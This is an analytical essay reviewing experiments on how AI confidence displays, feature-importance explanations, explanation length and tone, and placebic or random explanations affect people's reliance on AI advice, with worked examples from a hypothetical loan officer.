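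However, the people with the diagram seem to have skipped mostly searches they didn't need. They searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. People without marks searched on 34% overall, with no significant difference between right and wrong answers. The searches that the diagram replaced would probably mostly have confirmed a right answer, which may be why accuracy didn't fall. The danger is greater with a model whose mistakes come with low uncertainty, because people using the diagram would then skip searches they need.

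### One kind of highlight, two quantities

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) varied the quantity that highlights represented while keeping their appearance the same. Thirty employees of one American technology company fixed faulty Python code written by Codex, an early AI programming model from OpenAI. Each did one task without highlights and two with highlights on suspect tokens.

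In one version, the highlights marked tokens to which Codex had given a probability below 0.694. In the other, they marked tokens that a programmer would probably edit. To predict these edits, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same code, six per task, and highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. The two versions highlighted almost the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters across the three tasks.

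One program, for example, converted numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based version highlighted only that "0". The probability-based version highlighted correct words such as "if", "else" and "return", where the model could have continued the code differently.

| | No highlights | Token probability | Predicted edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
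| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones and found them more useful, but the differences in tests passed were not significant. Programmers left 53.5% of the tokens in the edit-based set unchanged when there were no highlights, and 35.3% when those tokens were highlighted. Highlighting the probability-based set made almost no difference (76.8% unchanged without highlights, 73.9% with them), so colour alone did little to change what people edited.

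This is good evidence about content because the form was the same, but it probably overstates what a real product could achieve. The researchers had effectively seen the corrected programs before choosing the highlights, whereas a product would have to predict edits to uncorrected code. A system trained on edits also can't learn about mistakes that programmers overlook.

Highlights also can't mark missing code. Deleting the "0" made the base 7 program pass its tests, but it still failed in one special case. Three of the nine people with edit-based highlights submitted the program with this bug, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted it sooner. Several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

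Readers of the medical answers may have made the same assumption. The marks were based on the model's token probabilities, which had not helped the programmers, and any word below the threshold stayed unmarked. If readers took the unmarked words as verified, this could explain why marking words raised agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. The study didn't test this explanation.

### A label, a bubble or a percentage

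Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested indicators for a whole answer. They first interviewed eight chatbot users and surveyed 1,000. Some interviewees took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked. Someone who reads 85% as "15% of this is wrong" takes even a whole-answer score as information about the answer's parts.

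The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong. It came with one of five indicators or none:

- a label saying that confidence was high or low
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
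- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then gave their trust and overall impression again.

At first, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with the label (by 0.13 standard deviations) or the source icons (by 0.16) than with the percentage. These differences disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right.

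Comparing the label with the bubble comes closest to testing form alone. People had a slightly better impression of the chatbot with the label (0.13 standard deviations), but the researchers report no significant difference in trust. This comparison may not completely isolate form, because the label came with the words "Learn more". The percentage and the label also differ in content, because participants weren't told that "high" meant 85%.

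The experiment can't show whether the indicators help people catch mistakes, because participants made no decisions. The closest measure is their ratings of accuracy. On a five-point scale, they rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though one of the wrong answers recommended a starting dose five times too high. High-confidence indicators raised the rating by about as much as being right did (3.77 against 3.62 for low confidence). The type of confidence indicator did not significantly change how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. Such an effect was very unlikely because the researchers attached high and low confidence equally to right and wrong answers.

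A display that makes people trust an AI more does not necessarily help them catch its mistakes. In the *Hide or Highlight* experiment (Do and Geyer, 2025), people trusted a chatbot more when it hid or blurred doubtful content than when it expressed factuality in other ways. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested a design that coloured every phrase by a factuality score. People preferred and trusted this design, and found answers easier to check with it than with plain text. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), the display highlighted the facts from the question that an AI's reasoning relied on. Under time pressure, this helped people recognise right answers, but it also tended to convince them that wrong answers were right.

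### An experiment that would separate content from form

The medical study changed the level of detail, the method of calculation and the visual form together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design by arguing that each level needs its own method and display, and that forcing them into one format would be unrealistic. Their argument is reasonable for a designer choosing among three finished products, but it doesn't justify attributing the results to the level of detail.

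A single format can show confidence at all three levels. Shading can colour each word by its own score, every word of a claim by the claim's score, or the whole answer by one overall score. A list of percentages under the answer can show the same three sets of scores. To keep the scoring method constant too, researchers could have the model answer each question 20 times and count how often each word, claim and conclusion recurred.

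This gives six groups. If readers can see the exact number by pointing at a colour, the shading and the list give them the same information, so any difference in results between the two formats for the same scores comes from presentation. Within one format, differences in results between marking words, claims and whole answers come from content, including how much there is to read.

Two more groups would see the claim scores shuffled among the claims, one group as shading and the other as a list. They would see as many marks as the groups with real claim scores, but the marks would not show which claims to doubt. If shuffled scores reduced web searches as much as real ones did, people would be responding just to the presence of marks. A ninth group would see no marks.

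The researchers would need far more than eight questions and an AI about as accurate as a real one. They should record agreement with right and wrong answers separately, along with searches and final accuracy. With 150 people in each group, the experiment would need 1,350 participants, about a quarter of the number who rated Warren and colleagues' screenshots.

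## The same reasons in another format, length or tone

A loan officer who knows that the system is 90% sure may still want to know why it recommends refusal. Many systems answer with feature importance, a measure of how much each input, or feature, pushed the prediction up or down. Suppose the bank's model gives the average applicant a 30% chance of defaulting and gives this applicant 90%. The figures might look like this:

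| Fact about the applicant | Effect on the predicted chance of default |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point (average applicant) | 30% |
| Two missed payments | +35 points |
| Debts equal to half her income | +20 points |
| Four months in her current job | +10 points |
| Owns her home | −5 points |
| Prediction | 90% |

The bank could shade these facts on the application form, using red for those that raised the prediction, green for those that lowered it, and stronger colour for larger effects. It could also draw a bar for each fact, or write a paragraph beginning "The main reason is the two missed payments, which add 35 points."

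A bar chart with a labelled scale and a paragraph that gives every figure can contain the same information. The shaded form contains less, because the officer can see that the missed payments mattered more than the debts but can't recover the 35 and the 20. Two charts can also differ in content. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues compare plain bar charts with more elaborate ones such as waterfall plots, in which each bar starts where the last one ended. A waterfall plot shows that the effects add up to the prediction, but the extra information may make the chart harder to read.

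### Highlights, a bar chart and a paragraph

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared all three formats. Participants predicted whether 15 students at Portuguese universities would graduate or drop out. For each student, they read a table of grades, family background and finances, made an initial choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15.

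The analysis covers 283 people in four groups, one of which saw no explanation. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched to its answer 42.9% of the time.

| Explanation | Time on the final choice, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching, compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highlights in the table | 1.9 times | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.4) |
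| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Paragraph | 4.0 times | 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7) |

Spillner and colleagues report odds ratios of 4.9 for the chart and 6.5 for the paragraph, but describe them as how many times "as likely" people were to switch. At the baseline settings of their model, a person had a 36% chance of switching with no explanation, 74% with the chart and 79% with the paragraph, so either explanation made switching about twice as likely. The odds ratio of 6.5 applies only to people with no experience of AI. For those with some experience, the model multiplies it by 0.28, which gives about 1.8.

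Even these effects may not come from the format, because the two formats with large effects were tested with a different AI. The groups with no explanation and with highlights took part in a first round, in which the researchers chose the AI's suggestions in advance and worked backwards to its reasons. The chart and paragraph groups took part in a second round, which used a real model that the researchers had limited to the same accuracy. The chart and the paragraph can be compared fairly with each other, but the difference between 4.9 and 6.5 is tiny compared with the width of the intervals.

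The paragraph also differed from the chart in content, although Spillner and colleagues say that all the explanations contained the same information. ChatGPT wrote the paragraphs from the importance figures and added possible reasons for them that weren't in the chart. One student had enrolled when unemployment was 8.9%, and his paragraph suggested that a stable economy might have helped him find part-time work or an internship. The paragraph also gave no figures for the size of each effect, which the chart showed. If people found the paragraph more convincing, they may have been responding to ChatGPT's extra reasons.

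Participants often barely looked at the explanations, spending less than five seconds on them in 44.8% of cases. The median time for a final choice was 5.9 seconds. In the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those tested missed it or didn't follow it. Even a careful person had little reason to study that explanation, because it came with the easiest student in the set and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because harder cases took longer.

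The researchers planned to test how task design and explanation format affect trust. They dropped that plan when they saw how briefly people looked, and explored the data instead, so their results are better treated as ideas to test than as findings.

The AI's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, but they would have scored about 73% by copying the AI every time. When they disagreed with the AI, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. People without AI experience who read the paragraph switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). Experienced people who saw the chart switched more often when the AI was wrong (59%) than when it was right (53%). The researchers ran no significance tests on these smaller groups.

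Text also did well in an experiment on judging whether online claims were credible. Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, assigned 375 people to work alone or with an AI that explained its ratings in text, audio, graphics or a combination. People rated the claims more accurately with text or audio than with graphics, and adding text or audio to the graphics also helped. But the researchers built each explanation from values that matched the claim's true credibility, so anyone who accepted more of the advice became more accurate. The experiment shows that people followed the AI more closely when its explanations used words, but not whether words would have helped them catch a mistake.

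People don't always perform best with the format they prefer. Robbemond and colleagues cite an experiment by Szymanski and others in which participants preferred graphical explanations but did better with text when identifying the reading time of a news article.

### When checking is cheap

Mazes allow a cleaner comparison of formats, because a person can see whether a proposed route works. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed people mazes with four possible exits, only one of them reachable. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

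In the second of their five studies, 170 people saw the route highlighted on the maze, and another 170 read it as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). Both displays give the same information, since someone looking at the maze can draw the route from the list or write the list from the route. People over-relied on the AI more with the written directions than with the highlighted route, in both medium and hard mazes. They over-relied about as much as people who saw only the suggested exit.

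The highlight group's data came from the first study, and the researchers recruited the written group afterwards, so participants were not randomly assigned to a format. This is less of a worry than the change of AI in the student experiment, because the AI and the procedure stayed the same.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the result by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. Suppose that a correct exit earns a bonus of 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking always leads to the right exit. Someone who follows the AI blindly earns 40 cents on average, and someone who checks earns 50. Checking is therefore worthwhile for anyone who would do the work for less than 10 cents. A person who would trace a highlighted route for 4 cents, but would want 15 cents to decode a list of directions, will check the route and not the list.

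With a bonus of 1 cent, checking would gain her only a fifth of a cent, and she wouldn't bother with either. The researchers did find less over-reliance when a correct exit paid 50 cents than when it paid 1. In another of their studies, highlighted routes reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes, where working alone took the most effort, but not detectably in easy or medium ones. When the researchers coloured the rest of the route blue after it crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw this never followed a wrong suggestion. In the last study, which measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation, they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlights than for written directions.

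This account fits the mazes well, but the student experiment only in part. Participants there spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them, which makes sense if they saw little to gain from checking. But the account doesn't explain why a paragraph would make people switch more often than no explanation. People who find an explanation too much trouble can ignore it, and should then behave as if it weren't there, as they seem to have done with the written directions. In the student experiment, though, people took four times as long with a paragraph as with no explanation. If the higher rate of switching wasn't due to the change of AI, they probably read some of the text and found it persuasive.

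The two experiments also differ in what a check can reveal. A route through a wall is wrong, and anyone who follows it closely will find out. With feature importance, the loan officer can read that missed payments added 35 points, confirm that the applicant missed two payments, and still not know whether this applicant will repay. A clearer chart would save her time without making the recommendation much easier to verify. The explanation might expose a mistake if it showed that the prediction relied on a fact she knew to be false or irrelevant, but many wrong predictions rest on true facts. Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to highlights that only mark what influenced a prediction.

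### Changing one thing at a time

Designers choose how to calculate feature importance as well as how to show it, and different calculation methods can give different figures for the same prediction. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance of default for an applicant with neither missed payments nor heavy debts, 20% for an applicant with only one of these problems, and 60% for an applicant with both.

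A simple method called Occlusion-1 resets one fact to a normal value and leaves the others alone. Removing either problem from the last applicant lowers her risk from 60% to 20%, so each gets 40 points. The two figures add up to 80, although the two problems together raised her risk by only 50 points. SHAP, a more popular method, averages the effect of a fact over every order in which the facts could be added. Missed payments add 10 points if added first and 40 if added second, for an average of 25. Heavy debts also get 25, so the SHAP figures add up to 50. The officer can't work out one set of figures from the other without more information about the model, so changing the method changes the content of the explanation.

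Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, compared SHAP and Occlusion-1 as explanations for QCancer, a program that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. One of their fictional patients is a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has difficulty swallowing and a predicted risk of 31.9%. Occlusion-1 gives 30.8 percentage points to the difficulty swallowing, meaning that without it her predicted risk would be 1.1%, and 28.7 to her age. The researchers expected people to find Occlusion-1 easier to understand than SHAP because each figure shows how the prediction would change without one factor.

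Researchers showed members of the public and medical students three displays: SHAP as a chart, Occlusion-1 as a chart, and Occlusion-1 as text. Participants said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more than the SHAP ones. But when the researchers looked at the two Occlusion-1 formats separately, only the text version did better than the SHAP chart. They conclude that a preference for text probably explains the result.

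A two-by-two table shows how researchers could separate the effects of an explanation's content and its presentation, and what they couldn't learn this way. The ratings are invented and use a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Chart | Text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 4.0 | Not tested |
| Occlusion-1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Researchers who tested only the SHAP chart and the Occlusion-1 text would see a difference of 0.8 and might attribute it to the simpler method. Adding the Occlusion-1 chart would let them attribute 0.2 to the method and 0.6 to the text, provided nothing else differs between the conditions. But in Rago and colleagues' displays, facts that lowered the risk were blue in the SHAP chart and green in the Occlusion-1 chart, and the instructions for reading the figures also differed.

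The empty cell matters because text might not help every kind of content. If SHAP in words scored 4.6, text would add 0.6 points whichever method the designer used. If it scored 3.5, text would help with Occlusion-1 and hurt with SHAP. The second result is quite possible, because an Occlusion-1 explanation such as "Without difficulty swallowing, her risk would be 1.1%" is easy to read, while SHAP's average over many combinations of symptoms is hard to put into words. Researchers call it an interaction when the effect of text depends on the method, and they can detect one only by filling all four cells.

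Delaunay's doctoral thesis, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (2024), and a 2025 paper by Delaunay and colleagues both tested explanation techniques in different representations. The paper paired each of three techniques (feature importance, rules and counterfactuals) with each of two representations (graphics and text). Technique mainly affected how well people understood the explanation, and representation affected how confident they were. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a bank that chose its display by asking officers how confident they felt could easily pick the wrong one.

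### More words for the same answer

Text usually takes longer to read than a chart, so a comparison of formats is often a comparison of lengths too. In the study of language models and their readers described earlier, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of text explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident that the model's answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

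A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose readers of short explanations give right answers a 70% chance of being correct and wrong answers 65%. With long explanations, they give 80% and 75%. Their confidence has risen by 10 points, but the gap between right and wrong answers is still 5 points. If the model is right half the time, their average estimate has also risen from 67.5% to 77.5%, further from the true 50%. Steyvers and colleagues' readers already tended to overestimate the models' accuracy with ordinary explanations, so making them more confident was unhelpful.

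A long explanation from a colleague can be some evidence that she knows the subject, because someone who is bluffing may run out of reasons after one sentence. Language models can write a full page just as easily for a wrong answer, so the length of their explanations isn't evidence that they are right. Readers who have learned from people that detail is a good sign may treat it the same way in chatbots.

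Matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence worked better than making every explanation longer. The matched wording changed the content by giving readers a clue about which answers were right. Extra length gave no such clue, because it was added to explanations of right and wrong answers alike.

Extra length could still help if it added the right content. A paragraph that mentions only the missed payments may mislead an officer who would have changed her mind if she knew the applicant was a homeowner. To test length by itself, a researcher could write the four facts and their effects in 40 words and again in 120, without adding or dropping any of them. The student experiment couldn't isolate the effect of length because its paragraphs were longer than the charts and also contained new reasons.

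### A joke, a command or a plain statement

Language models also make it easy to rewrite an explanation in a different tone. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, tested the effect of tone in three tasks, each with a different group of people. In the first, people read an AI-written advertisement, which served as the explanation, and rated how much they wanted to watch fictional films. In the second, they rated their agreement with proposals on controversial subjects such as school uniforms, and the AI always argued in favour. In the third, they saw the AI's score for a defendant's risk of reoffending and its reasons, then rated the risk themselves.

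Everyone rated the same items three times: without an explanation, with one in a neutral tone, and with one in an assigned tone. The assigned tone was neutral, formal, authoritative, humorous, or a fifth tone that was romantic for the films and casual for the other tasks. The researchers measured how much ratings changed between the second and third rounds. People assigned to the neutral tone saw it twice, which let the researchers account for the effect of rating the items again.

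| Task | People | Did the change in ratings depend on tone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanting to watch a film | 292 | Not detectably (p = 0.18) |
| Agreeing with a proposal | 338 | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Judging the risk of reoffending | 215 | Not detectably (p = 0.95) |

The effect on opinions came from the humorous tone, which moved people away from the AI's side of the argument and differed significantly from the neutral, formal and authoritative tones. One humorous version compared cancelling student loans to "a financial spa day", and Okoso and colleagues suggest that such jokes made the argument seem less credible. Tone also affected how confident people were in their opinions and in their judgments of reoffending, but the evidence for both effects was weaker (p = 0.046 and 0.042), and no two tones differed significantly from each other.

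The effect of humour may be smaller in ordinary use. Participants had just read the same argument in plain language, so the joke was a sudden change of tone, and some complained about the inconsistency. People who saw only the humorous version might find it less jarring. Testing this would require giving each group a single tone from the start.

According to the paper, older people were more influenced by tone, but the significant results behind this claim come only from the film task. Age correlated positively with the change in people's ratings under the formal tone (0.31) and negatively under the romantic one (−0.31). Each correlation accounts for about 10% of the variation in its group. Neither shows that older people were more easily influenced. The formal-tone correlation, for example, would also appear if older people's ratings stayed the same and younger people's fell. Men and women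 also reacted differently to tone when rating films and judging reoffending, but comparisons within the individual tones were not significant. With three tasks, five tones, five personality traits, age and sex to combine, a few significant results are likely to occur by chance.

Okoso and colleagues say they changed only the tone of their explanations, not the content, but their examples show how hard that is. In the neutral version of the argument about student loans, cancelling the debt "can reduce" graduates' financial stress. In the authoritative version, it "will decisively reduce" it, which is a stronger claim. The formal version made a similar change by adding that the stress would be relieved "substantially". A bank that asks a language model to make its explanations sound more professional should compare the new sentences with the old ones for changes like these, because an officer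 who saw only the new version could not notice them.

The experiment measured influence but did not show whether any tone led to better decisions. Whether someone wants to watch a film has no right answer, and neither do most of the controversial proposals. For reoffending, the researchers recorded how far each person's rating moved between the two tones, ignoring the direction. So a person who moved towards the AI's score counted as equally influenced as one who moved the same distance away from it.

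## Explanations that carry little or no information

An officer's screen might read "Refuse, because the system's analysis supports refusal." This has the form of an explanation but gives her no more information than "Refuse" alone. Sentences like this contain no reasons for the recommendation, so if she accepts more recommendations after reading them, reasons can't be the cause of the increase.

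Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, call explanations that carry little or no information placebic, by analogy with a placebo pill. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to plan a day's meals with a nutrition app. The meals were for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

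Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic explanations, such as that the app needed their details because the algorithm required them. The other ten read that the app used age, weight and height to calculate calorie needs, and also saw the app's certainty about a recommendation.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the app and its algorithm trustworthy (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
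| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Felt they understood how the app reached its results (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. They ran no significance tests because the groups were small. Even the difference between no salads and four could be luck (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The similarity between placebic and real explanations is just as uncertain. Six of the ten people given real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three of the ten given placebic ones, and a larger study might not find the same gap.

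The placebic text also contained some information. People read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is uninformative, but the claim that salad works best is directly relevant to the choice. All four people in this group who picked the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. A cleaner test would have made the same claim to the group without explanations and left out only the reason.

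We also can't tell whether the salad was the right choice, because the mother was willing to eat it only if avoiding it would affect the result too much, and the app was a mock-up that did no real calculation. The study measured acceptance and trust.

### A reason at the photocopier

The idea came from a field experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 adults at a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and some also heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

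| Favour | Agreed, no reason | Agreed, empty reason | Agreed, real reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues argue that people habitually agree to a small request that comes with a reason, and consider what the reason is only when the request is larger.

In the famous result, 9 of 15 people agreed to a small favour when given no reason, and 14 of 15 agreed when given an empty one. A post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the standard error of that 33-point difference at 14 points, so the true effect could be from about 5 to 60 points. The post also criticises popular accounts for leaving out the large favours, where the empty reason had no effect. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason,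 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. Since 93% agreed to the small favour after the empty reason, a real reason could hardly have raised agreement further.

Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that people at copying machines paid attention to reasons. Fewer agreed to the request when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Two of her studies also failed to reproduce the original pattern, though she had changed the wording. According to the blog post, Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one their original experiment is usually cited for.

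Even if the photocopier result is solid, it might not carry over to AI advice. Refusing a stranger is awkward, and any excuse may make it more so, but ignoring an app isn't rude. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. They saw AI predictions either alone or with "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but didn't reflect how the AI worked. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw the bogus explanations, the opposite of the photocopier effect.

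### Words highlighted at random

Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. That question has a right answer, so they could measure accuracy. Accuracy rose with highlights on the words the model relied on, but also with highlights on random words. Guo and colleagues give a confidence interval for each gain.

| Display | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
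| Real highlights | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Random highlights | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights appear to deliver 70% of the benefit of real ones, but the two intervals overlap a good deal. If the groups were about the same size, the interval for the 3-point gap between real and random highlights is roughly 0 to 6 points. The model's choice of which words to highlight may therefore have added anything from nothing to nearly as much as the random highlights did.

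The meaning of the 7-point gain depends on the comparison group. Guo and colleagues define the gain as the difference between people who have the review, the AI's prediction and the explanation, and people who have only the review and the prediction. On that definition, the prediction itself can't account for the 7 points. But they don't say which of Lai and Tan's groups they used as the baseline. If that group saw only the review, the 7 points would include the benefit of being told the AI's answer.

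The random highlights might have made people read more carefully. Coloured words break up a paragraph, and a reader trying to work out why they are highlighted may notice a suspicious phrase nearby.

They might also have made the AI look more competent, so that people followed it more often. Suppose the AI is right on 85% of reviews, and people who ignore it are right on 50%. If they follow the AI on an additional 20% of reviews, their accuracy rises by 0.2 × (85 − 50), or 7 points, without any closer reading. The two accounts differ on the reviews that the AI got wrong, where closer reading should raise accuracy and greater trust should lower it. Guo and colleagues give only a single average for all reviews, so their results can't distinguish between the two accounts.

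Chance is a poor explanation for all 7 points, since the interval excludes zero, but it could explain some of them. If all three gains were measured against the same baseline group, and its members happened to be unusually bad at spotting fakes, every display would look more effective than it was.

### Reading in what isn't there

People can also infer more from a real explanation than it contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation: a description of the model's structure, a map of which combinations of inputs lead to which prediction, a counterfactual, and feature importance. For each one, participants judged one statement about something the explanation conveyed and one about something it left open.

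A counterfactual such as "with €200 more income a month you would have got the loan" doesn't show which factor mattered most, but an applicant may still think it was her income.

With all four kinds, people more easily recognised what the explanation conveyed than what it left open. They understood feature importance and the map best, but also drew unsupported conclusions from those two most often. People who misread an explanation in this way were more confident than people who saw its limits.

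The bank's officers could easily make such a mistake. In the earlier example of an applicant with missed payments and heavy debts, the SHAP method attributed 25 points of her risk to the missed payments. An officer might conclude that her risk would fall by 25 points without them, when it would fall by 40. The 25-point figure is correct and the chart is easy to read, but the figure doesn't measure how much her risk would fall without the missed payments.

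Xuan and colleagues' ranking of the four kinds is less certain than the general finding, because each kind came with its own pair of statements. Some of the difference between kinds may therefore reflect how tempting a particular statement was. It still seems unwise to judge a display by whether people say they understand it.

### Written reasons for a skin diagnosis

In the study described in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4V, an OpenAI model long since overtaken by newer ones, wrote reasons for whatever skin diagnosis a separate image classifier had given. Three dermatologists later rated the explanations, and the researchers sorted them into high and low quality. In August 2026, DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* reported that people without medical training found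 the explanations convincing even when these were "intentionally low quality", but nobody had made them bad on purpose.

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether 12 pictures showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classifier was right on 10 of them. Everyone judged each picture with and without the AI's help. All groups saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or GPT-4V's written reasons.

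| Type of help | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if the displays mainly made people follow the AI more. Written reasons had the largest effect in both cases. Compared with the bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people always reacted this way, written reasons would give better average accuracy than the bare prediction with any AI that is right more than 58% of the time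 (6.5 ÷ (6.5 + 4.8)).

That counts in their favour, but averages give a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, and patients would not. The differences in final accuracy between the four types of help weren't statistically significant, but written reasons did significantly more harm when the AI was wrong (p = 0.035).

When the AI was right, written reasons rated low-quality helped people about 12 points more than low-quality heat maps and about 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar images. Zewe's news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, makes the broader claim that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint compared formats, so it doesn't establish that a bad paragraph persuades people more than a good one. The formats may differ because a heat map that highlights healthy skin looks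 wrong to anyone, while a vague paragraph still reads well.

GPT-4V's reasons also carried some information. They rarely mentioned signs that were absent from the picture, but they often relied on ambiguous ones. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the two halves of the mole didn't match. A dermatologist would know that a harmless mole can also have mismatched halves.

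In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a picture. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the prediction with written reasons raised it by 17.7, but the difference wasn't significant. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them.

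The physicians may have followed the AI's wrong advice, but their accuracy started at 11.5% and had little room to fall. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The lay participants started at about 70% on a question with two possible answers, so every switch to a wrong answer was a switch away from the right one and lowered their accuracy.

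Xu and colleagues try to address the difference between the tasks by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students, more of whom were "deferential", meaning they were right only on pictures that the AI also got right. This label mixes deference with lack of skill, because someone who knows little about skin disease will probably misdiagnose the few pictures the AI got wrong even if she doesn't trust the AI at all. Even so, the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when written reasons came before the physician's own diagnosis than when they came after it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, presents this as the weak point in the physicians' defences.

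### An uninformative control

No group in the dermatology study saw an explanation of the same length and tone that contained no information about the picture, so we can't tell how much of the public's response came from the remarks about borders and colours and how much from fluent medical prose. Eiband and colleagues propose that researchers include this kind of "placebic" explanation as a baseline, in addition to the usual group that gets no explanation.

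Suppose the bank ran such a test with a system that is right on 80 of 100 applications. The figures are invented.

| What officers see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation only | 70% | 50% | 66% | 66 |
| Recommendation with empty reasons | 80% | 60% | 76% | 72 |
| Recommendation with real reasons | 85% | 40% | 76% | 80 |

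Real reasons lead to 14 more correct decisions than the bare recommendation. Empty reasons lead to 6 more, so the content of the real reasons accounts for only the other 8. If the bank had recorded only acceptance, it would have found 76% with both real and empty reasons and concluded that the content made no difference. Eiband and colleagues' count of salads has the same weakness, because it measures only acceptance.

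The subtraction works only if the empty version matches the real one in everything except information, including length, layout, tone and any claim about how good the advice is. The empty version must also do no harm. Random highlights can distract people, and "because the algorithm calculated it" can sound evasive. If the empty reasons annoyed the officers and lowered their accuracy, the real reasons would look more informative than they were. Keeping the group with no explanation lets the bank detect this, because officers given empty reasons would be less accurate than officers given none.

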